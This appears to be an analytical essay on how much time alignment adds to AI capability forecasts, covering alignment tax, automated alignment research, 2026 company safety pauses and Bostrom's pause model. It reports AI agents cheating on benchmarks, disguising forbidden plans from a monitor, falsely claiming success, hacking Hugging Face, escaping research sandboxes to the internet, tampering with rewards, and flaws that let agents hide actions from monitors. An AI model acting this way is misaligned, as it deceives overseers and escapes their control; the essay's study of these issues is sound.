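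Alignment can also cause a long delay when it adds little expense and doesn't hurt performance. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* gives the example of training advanced AI systems to have human values. The resulting system might cost little extra and perform very well, but this method is probably harder to get right than others, so it would take longer to get working.

Leike reports that for GPT-3, OpenAI spent about nine months collecting examples, having people compare the model's answers, training it on their judgments and evaluating the result. OpenAI could later produce a pretty good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. These figures cover the kind of alignment that makes a model useful, and Leike warns against extrapolating them. He expects the same techniques to stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

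*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats the safety tax as varying with capability. Some problems have solutions that keep working as the technology grows. Fire-resistant materials, for example, protect much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Other problems, like computer security, need new work with every advance. Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

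A rising safety tax can cause a delay. In an invented example, developers have spent $100 billion on capability and $10 billion on safety, and this 10% tax is enough. They then spend another $100 billion on capability and reach a level that requires a 50% tax, or $100 billion of safety work in total, which leaves them $90 billion short. If the field can usefully spend $45 billion a year on safety, catching up takes two years. It takes longer if some of the work must be done in sequence, which Cotton-Barratt notes his functions don't capture.

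If he is right that the requirement varies, no single estimate of alignment time fits every milestone. Two years might be too long for the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone and far too short for superintelligence.

### The case that little time is left to add

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 also supports a more optimistic view. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. According to Leike, people on average significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the model more useful, so in this respect the alignment tax was negative.

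*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a significant alignment tax on advanced AI looks increasingly unlikely. It reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. If customers want aligned systems, companies will fund alignment work while they build the product, and the time it takes will already be part of the trends that forecasters extrapolate.

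But customers don't always reward safety measures. Leike thinks that losing even 10% of performance to such measures might be too much where customers can switch easily. He points out that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used, though the products also differed in other ways.

Even if the alignment tax is negative on average, alignment could still add time. Most alignment work could make products better, but the easiest transformative system to build could still be dangerous, and the easiest trustworthy one could take another five years.

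Shah argued that developers have to align a transformative model to profit from it. In a stronger version of his argument, alignment is the main limit on usable AGI, because few governments or company boards would accept a system that they believed had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. If developers can't deploy AGI until people are confident in it, usable AGI arrives at about the same time as aligned AGI, and a forecast of usable AGI needs no extra time added for alignment. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that misbehaviour can already stop a release.

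This argument includes alignment time in the forecast but doesn't shorten it, so the forecaster still has to estimate how long alignment will take. If today's techniques stop working on tasks that people struggle to evaluate, as Leike expects, extrapolating from today's models gives too early a date for usable AGI. The argument also doesn't apply to milestones such as the Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company can build and use internally without persuading the public of anything.

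### Handing alignment research to AI

AI systems might shorten the time alignment takes by doing much of the research, as Cotra suggested. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, blame slow progress in alignment on a shortage of human researchers. They built AI agents that outperformed people on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether AI can help alignment researchers as much as it is helping to build new models. If AI doubled the speed of both, two years of alignment work would take one year, but models would also make two years of progress in that year.

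Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried automated research on ten failures that existing tests can measure. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards). For each failure, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
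2. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
4. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure, and disqualified the method if the model had become significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
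5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give it 57%.

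The agents improved the model on all ten failures, and Anthropic reports that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also reduced almost all the failures under Petri, an automated tool that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

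Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose ideas, and gave them up to eight hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour and, on average, outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%, but the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

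In an experiment closer to what a company would need, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index (156 and 158), so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI system could align a much stronger successor. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for scores on Petri, the tool that produced both percentages.

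### Known failures and robust alignment

These results are good evidence that AI can shorten the time it takes to fix a failure that researchers know how to measure. The paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, although the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, has a broader title. The 60 hours don't include the time people had already spent identifying the ten failures, building the benchmarks and checking that the benchmarks worked.

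How much time automation saves depends on how much of the work consists of improving a model's scores. Suppose aligning a model takes 24 months, with 18 spent improving its scores and six spent deciding what to test and whether to believe the results. If AI makes only the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 7.8 months. If the first part takes six months and the second takes 18, the same speed-up reduces the total to 18.6 months.

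Some failures would also be slow to study even with a good test. Each of the five agents made roughly 30 attempts per failure within two days, because training took only half an hour. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked for five days, 30 attempts in a row would take five months. Running more agents wouldn't fully solve this, since later attempts build on earlier ones. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading one another's results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%, though each figure comes from a single run. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

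Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a failure may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, so a developer that aligned a model in 60 hours and then spent months training it to do research might have to align it again.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognize it. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that its monitor caught most cases, because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but says future models may not do so.

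In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage it. They worry most about tasks that have no clear standard of success and where human judgment is unreliable, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model that will have real power. Agents trained on people's approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice. On impossible coding tasks, where failure is easy to detect, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

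Combining many results into one judgment is another such task. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be about 10%. Papers written by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share such a mistake.

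Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fixing the benchmarks in advance, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's argument was convincing. Robust alignment requires such judgments, because developers can't safely give a system the power to do serious harm and watch what happens. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here a company could deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest breaking hard judgments into easier ones, or training agents on tasks people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. Neither method is ready, and until one is, automation could bring forward the date when a developer believes its system is aligned much more than the date when the system is actually aligned.

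## Safety delays at AI companies

AI companies have already held back models and training runs for safety reasons, and the lengths of those delays can be compared with these estimates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The company said it spent more than six months of that time making the model safer and more aligned. Dating GPT-4's abilities by its release would therefore place them about seven months too late. Only part of the interval was safety work, because OpenAI was also preparing a product and some of the alignment work made the model more useful, for example by improving its factual accuracy.

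In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training as well as releases. Several of the delays affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The tasks and their surrounding software are called RL environments. The summer pauses followed security incidents. During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered real computer systems during evaluations.

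| Company | What it delayed | Stated reason | Length | Did the capability already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-4 | Safety and alignment work | About seven months, to March 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Changes to its RL environments | Tasks that rewarded cheating, and other faults | About a month, from April 2026 | No, the work was for later training |
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models meant for release | Security, monitoring and alignment | Two weeks in summer 2026 | Only in less trained versions |
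| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Evidence of alignment, and a more secure training environment | More than two weeks, until 28 August | No |
| OpenAI | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Misuse for hacking, and unauthorised actions by the model | Several weeks, to early September | Yes |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL training | Containment and monitoring | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | No |
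| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, and their use of tools | A gap in network restrictions | 11 days, to 1 October | Yes for use, no for further training |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment | Cancelled, with a successor 50 days later | Yes |
| Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | Higher safety and security standards | At least six weeks, from November to January | No |

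Adding up the delays would give a misleading total, because some overlapped and other work continued during them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some work but that neither was stopping.

### Pauses in training

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used its two-week pause to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring to more of its work. The largest planned run stayed on hold while OpenAI trained and evaluated smaller models. That run restarted on 28 August, but the company was still holding back some smaller experiments at the start of September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

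Anthropic's pause was narrower. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped using its higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a program that detects attempts to escape from a training environment. Most RL had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still awaiting human review or an updated detector. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that this pause was probably much more expensive than Anthropic's halt to security evaluations, but that both companies' pauses were far narrower and shorter than a full pause would have been.

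A pause in training can delay the date a model reaches a given capability without delaying its release. Suppose a model needs ten weeks of training, and engineers then need two weeks to build tests for it. If the company pauses training for two weeks while the engineers build the tests, the model is finished two weeks late but is still ready for release on the original date. OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't said how much later any model arrived.

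Safety measures can also slow work down without stopping it, and nobody would record that delay as a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. At 20%, 10 weeks of monitored work would take 12 weeks if the supply of computing power were fixed.

### A capability date without a release

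OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, so there is a date when the model reached its capabilities but no release date. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had caused the worse behaviour and to keep refining the underlying model. GPT-6.1 Astra's successor followed on 17 November.

The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model than they would have with an October launch. The release came 50 days after the announcement. The model must have existed before OpenAI could test it, so the interval from capability to release was at least 50 days, assuming that GPT-6.2 is at least as capable. This interval does not measure alignment time, because the date of alignment is still undetermined.

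A company may also let its own staff use a model while it delays release to customers. Rai reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the company's bar as particularly high for models it releases to users. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, nearly seven weeks before it released GPT-6.2. OpenAI did not say whether the models back in internal use included GPT-6.1. Such a delay would push back AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, because that definition requires the system to be on sale, but it would not necessarily push back a milestone that a company can reach internally.

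### Alignment, security and misuse

Companies often work on alignment, security and misuse safeguards during the same delay, but only the alignment work counts towards the time needed to make a system robustly aligned. Alignment work changes what a model tries to do, security work limits what the model can reach, and misuse safeguards stop people from using it to cause harm.

GPT-6 Astra's delay was largely about misuse. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. The release date had been unclear even before that, so outsiders can't calculate how late the model was. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI treats malicious users and a misaligned model as separate routes to harm, and reports different tests for each:

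- **Misuse.** When testers used jailbreaks to ask for forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.
- **Misaligned actions.** OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking exercises and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

A model could improve on one of these tests without improving on the other. For example, a model that followed a criminal's instructions without ever exceeding them would still need better misuse safeguards.

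The September pause was mostly about security. An agent's misbehaviour prompted it, but OpenAI spent the 11 days finding and closing ways out of its research environments. Teams of agents tried to escape, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. These repairs would not make an agent less inclined to look for other ways out.

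OpenAI gave two explanations for delaying its largest RL run. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead. Two weeks later it said it had been raising safety and security standards for the training environment. Both were probably true, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason contributed to the delay.

The clearest alignment delays are the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 and two events at Anthropic earlier in the year. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to collect rewards without doing the work properly. For instance, it piled on disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month and rebuilt the system for checking them. It found problems in over 10% of the environments and fixed those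 environments before using them again.

### What the companies had to achieve before resuming

The length of these delays depended on the companies' standards and the difficulty of the work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 when it met the company's own requirements, and a stricter company might have held it back for another year.

No outside body had to confirm that the problems were gone, either. In October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during an earlier review. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the fixes.

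Much of the work also happened before the delays began. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, including changes to the earliest stage of training and more careful grading during RL. Counting only the weeks the model was on hold leaves out the earlier work on those projects, and future models may need methods that nobody has started to develop.

The companies also knew roughly what they were trying to fix. As an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed RL environments, and in simulations the model broke out of its restricted environment and tampered with its own rewards. That is good evidence that repairing such environments prevents some dangerous behaviour. But Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, and it warns that future incidents may have different causes. The month it spent on repairs is weak evidence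 of how long it would take to find and fix those causes.

Even with present models, Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in training too long. Such mistakes would be harder to notice with a model much more capable than its reviewers, and a company could end a delay early because it wrongly believed the repair had worked. Aligning such a model robustly could take far longer than any of the delays in the table.

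### Pressure to keep going

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy instead includes a public list of safety goals. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, notes in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but makes clear that they are "no hard commitments". Anthropic could always have revised the old promise too, since it was part of the company's own policy.

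Nine months later Anthropic delayed its next model anyway. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. News reports differ on what was delayed. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes a pause in releases. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both the later start for training and a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

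Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted Anthropic's decision to delay the model. The company had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

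A six-week delay matters commercially because a company with a three-month lead would lose about half of that lead. Mathur reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the delay. The shares had started trading on 19 November, and Scripps News reports that the company's valuation reached $2 trillion that day before settling at around $1.3 trillion. The jump is some evidence against the idea that financial markets will always push companies to hurry, but investors who welcome a six-week delay might react very differently to a two-year one.

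Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. This is one of the few delays that apply directly to AI speeding up its own development. If the company trained four new models in a year, the waits would total 56 days. They would delay progress by less than that, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

### Amodei's extra year or two

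Amodei (2026) had called for a much longer slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that the risk of something going seriously wrong would be much lower if developers used a slowdown to spend "an extra year or two" advancing alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. He gives two reasons for calling for it now. The first is that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which speeds up progress. The second is that the agents that broke into Hugging Face did little damage mainly because their abilities were limited, and he worries that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned group could take over computers across the entire internet.

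He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive people to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those risks. If he is right, a year of alignment research is more useful when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones.

Amodei says the extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but he doesn't say it would be enough to align the models robustly, so it isn't an estimate of how long alignment takes. The extra time would also come before the critical capability exists, so it would delay that capability. The delay to GPT-6.1, by contrast, came after the model had been built.

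One company could hardly wait that long by itself. A year is nearly nine times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay, and at least as long as the gap Amodei sees between American and Chinese models. His plan therefore has three steps, and only the first depends on a single company:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
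2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some forms of agreement would need government support because they are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, and OpenAI made the same commitment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, joined the call for a slowdown. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that Altman warned that companies did not yet have adequate safeguards for the most capable systems. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

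By late November, the main result was more outside scrutiny, not an agreed slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) notes that an accord between the White House and AI companies recommended steps similar to Anthropic's, and he proposes laws that would go further. Mathur reports that under Amodei's plan, regulators could block a model's training or internal use as well as its commercial release.

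Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, and he expects large benefits from it. He also believes that companies can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. A slowdown of a year or two might be enough if alignment needs only somewhat more work of the kind companies already do. If it needs decades of research that has to happen in sequence, as in Soares's illustration, even the slowdown Amodei wants would end long before the research did.

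## Adding alignment time to a forecast

Estimates of the extra time needed for alignment range from weeks, as in recent company delays, to decades, as in Soares's illustration. To convert a capability date into an aligned date, a forecaster also needs to know when the alignment work happens and whether it takes people or computing power away from capability work.

### Three ways to combine the dates

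If alignment work can begin only once the capable system exists, the date it becomes aligned is the date it arrives plus the time needed to align it. A system that arrives in 2031 and takes two years to align is aligned in 2033.

If capability and alignment research run in parallel, the aligned date is the later of their finishing dates. If capability research finishes in 2031, alignment research that finishes in 2029 adds no time, while alignment research that finishes in 2034 adds three years. The chance that both have finished by a given year is usually lower than the chance for each one alone. If each has a median finishing date of 2031 and the two dates are independent, the chance that both finish by then is 25%, so the median aligned date is later than 2031.

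If alignment and capability research share staff and computing power, starting alignment work earlier delays the capability date. For example, a company with 100 researchers might need 300 researcher-years of capability work and 100 of alignment work, with everyone able to do either kind in any order. If everyone starts with capability, the system is capable after three years and aligned after four. If 25 people work on alignment from the start, it is both capable and aligned after four years. The capability date is a year later in the second plan, and the alignment time after it falls from one year to zero. Adding a year to that date would count the alignment work twice.

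Real projects probably mix these cases. Researchers can prepare some methods in advance, but they can't test the system until it is built. If the system arrives in 2031, the methods are ready in 2032 and testing takes a year, the aligned date is 2033.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A capable system arrives at the start of 2028 (30% chance), 2031 (40%) or 2040 (30%). Aligning it then takes half a year (50%), two years (30%) or five years (20%). The delay doesn't depend on the arrival date, so the probability of each combination is the product of the two chances. For example, arrival in 2028 with a half-year delay has a probability of 30% × 50% = 15%.

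| Capability date | Delay of half a year (50%) | Delay of two years (30%) | Delay of five years (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (30%) | Mid-2028: 15% | 2030: 9% | 2033: 6% |
| 2031 (40%) | Mid-2031: 20% | 2033: 12% | 2036: 8% |
| 2040 (30%) | Mid-2040: 15% | 2042: 9% | 2045: 6% |

The chance of a capable system by the end of 2031 is 30% + 40% = 70%. Only three combinations give an aligned system by then, and their probabilities add up to 15% + 9% + 20% = 44%.

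Adding a typical delay to the median capability date doesn't give the median aligned date. The median capability date is 2031 and half of all delays last only six months, so this method would give mid-2031. The chance of an aligned system by then is 44%, and it doesn't pass 50% until the start of 2033. Averages can be added this way, so the average aligned date is the average capability date plus the average delay of 1.85 years.

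Alignment might also never succeed. If there were a 10% chance of that, regardless of when the system arrived, the probability of an aligned system by the end of 2031 would fall from 44% to about 40%, and the probability by any later date would never exceed 90%.

### When early arrival means a longer delay

The example assumes a system arriving in 2028 is no harder to align than one arriving in 2040, although researchers would have had 12 fewer years to prepare. The last column below keeps the overall probability of each arrival date and each delay the same, but pairs the longest delays with the earliest arrivals. All the five-year delays follow arrival in 2028, and arrival in 2040 is always followed by a half-year delay.

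| By the end of | Capable | Aligned, delay independent of arrival | Aligned, longer delay after early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| 2031 | 70% | 44% | 30% |
| 2033 | 70% | 62% | 70% |
| 2040 | 100% | 85% | 100% |

The chance of an aligned system by the end of 2031 falls to 30%, but the chance of one by the end of 2033 rises. Early and very late dates for an aligned system both become less likely, while the average date stays the same. Treating the delay as independent of when the AI system arrives could badly mislead someone who cares mainly about the next few years.

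When alignment research runs alongside capability work, an earlier AGI leaves more alignment research to finish, as in Soares's illustration, so the delay is longer. Early arrival could also go with a shorter delay. If AGI arrives early because AI has become very good at research, the same AI might speed up the alignment work. Matching the shortest delays with the earliest arrivals would raise the chance of an aligned system by the end of 2031 to 50%.

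### A forecast that includes the chance of delay

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, includes possible delays in its calculation. The paper defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, and lists ten conditions for reaching it by 2043. Each condition's probability assumes that the earlier conditions have been met.

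| Condition | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
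| Delay caused by AI does not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The conditions for regulation and AI-caused delay together multiply the forecast by 0.63. Without them, it would be 0.63% instead of 0.40%. They lower the forecast much less than the technical conditions, which alone bring it down to about 1%.

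A 30% chance that regulation derails progress is consistent with different lengths of delay. Suppose transformative AGI would otherwise arrive in one of the 20 years from 2024 to 2043, each equally likely. A delay of exactly six years would push arrival past 2043 in 30% of cases, those where it would otherwise come in the last six years. A 30% chance of a permanent ban would reduce the probability of arrival by 2043 by the same amount, but with a 70% chance of no delay. Even a long delay doesn't count as derailment if the system still arrives by 2043.

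The delay included in the forecast also may not be spent on alignment. Governments might restrict AI to protect jobs, and a ban could stop alignment research along with other AI research. A misaligned system that did the work cheaply enough would also meet the definition, so the forecast is for the date the capability arrives, even with delays included.

Forecasters can make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying their probabilities, especially if they forget that success at one step makes the next more likely. This is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had allowed for such connections. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, assumes that the earlier conditions have been met, and would otherwise be much lower.

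A list can also include unnecessary conditions. One commenter on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* expected AI to transform the world long before it learned as quickly as people. Removing the learning-speed condition alone would raise the forecast from 0.4% to 1%.

Anyone who added "and the system is aligned by 2043" as an eleventh condition would face the same problems. They would have to estimate its probability assuming that the other ten had been met, including that regulation hadn't delayed progress for long. Without a long delay, researchers might have less time for alignment than they would have had otherwise. The forecaster would also have to consider that researchers could use a pause to finish the alignment work, rather than treat it only as an obstacle.

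### When one developer waits and another doesn't

With several developers, the first capable system and the first aligned one may come from different companies. Suppose developer A would reach a milestone in 2028 but delays it until 2030 so that its system is aligned by then, while developer B reaches it in 2029 without aligning its system. The first capable system then arrives in 2029 and the first aligned one in 2030.

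A's two-year slowdown delays the first capable system by only one year, because B builds one in 2029. Even if A slowed down by five years, the first capable system would still come in 2029. A forecaster who assumed that the whole industry would move at A's pace would therefore put the capability date too late. If A instead built its system in 2028 but held it back for two years of alignment work, the capability date would still be 2028.

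In the year between B's system and A's, A might also cut its alignment work short to keep its customers. Or B might use its system to build a more capable one, in which case A's system would be aligned in 2030 but no longer at the frontier.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) calls A's strategy burning a lead. He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead. A competitor might agree to stop as well if the case for more safety work were very strong. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that the largest data centres were idle.

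### Delay as a choice

Most of Bostrom's paper is about how long a pause should last. He divides the time until launch into two parts:

launch date = date AGI becomes available + chosen pause

This looks like the rule for alignment that follows capability, but the people in charge choose how long the pause lasts, and it may be shorter than the alignment work requires. The launch date is therefore a release date, which can come before the aligned date.

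In the simplest version that includes timing, Bostrom looks for the length of pause that maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average, which means about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. A successful launch would give them about 1,400 years, because better medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. A failed launch would kill everyone. Safety work lowers the chance of failure by a fixed percentage each year, so waiting makes sense until deaths during another year would reduce life expectancy by more than the extra safety would raise it.

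If the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, for example, it reaches about 19% after 9.4 years. Another year of safety work would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving a launch. That loss is also about two percentage points (2.5% × 81%), so the best time to launch is after 9.4 years.

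The table gives waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50%. The risks at launch follow from Bostrom's formula.

| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50% |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

A short pause in this model is not evidence that alignment is quick. Pauses are short when progress is fast and the work is soon done, but also when progress is so slow that waiting would lose more lives than it saves. In the first two rows, developers would release the system immediately with a 50% chance of catastrophe, even though robust alignment might be a century away or impossible.

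Bostrom also considers a version in which safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it in their work. In one set of scenarios, risk falls at 5% a year before AGI. Afterwards it falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% from then on. This version also gives less weight to later years and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. The table shows the results if launching today would carry an 80% risk.

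| Years until AGI | Best pause after AGI | Years until launch | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 years | 6.3 | 32% |
| 5 | 2.2 years | 7.2 | 31% |
| 10 | 1.3 years | 11.3 | 25% |
| 20 | 1.3 years | 21.3 | 15% |

The pause is longer when AGI arrives early because researchers have had less time to reduce the risk beforehand. If AGI were available today instead of in five years, the best launch date would be less than a year earlier. In every row, though, the system has at least a 15% chance of killing everyone when it launches, so it is far from robustly aligned.

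In Bostrom's calculation, when decision-makers can also speed up the work before AGI, the best plan in many scenarios is to reach AGI sooner and pause before launching it. With AGI ten years away and a starting risk of 50%, for instance, they would build it immediately if they could and launch it 1.3 years later. Amodei, by contrast, wants his extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The case for pausing after AGI is built depends on a burst of safety progress, which Bostrom assumes and has not measured, and on the developer being able to hold the finished system safely while the work continues.

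Bostrom then adds tests, so that developers decide when to launch as results come in. A system with a 20% risk of catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, with AGI available now and somewhat faster progress later, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk slightly, from 15% to 17%. Because launch dates depend on test results, even someone who knew exactly how developers would decide could give only a range of release dates.

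Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on the paper objected that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom says in the paper that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

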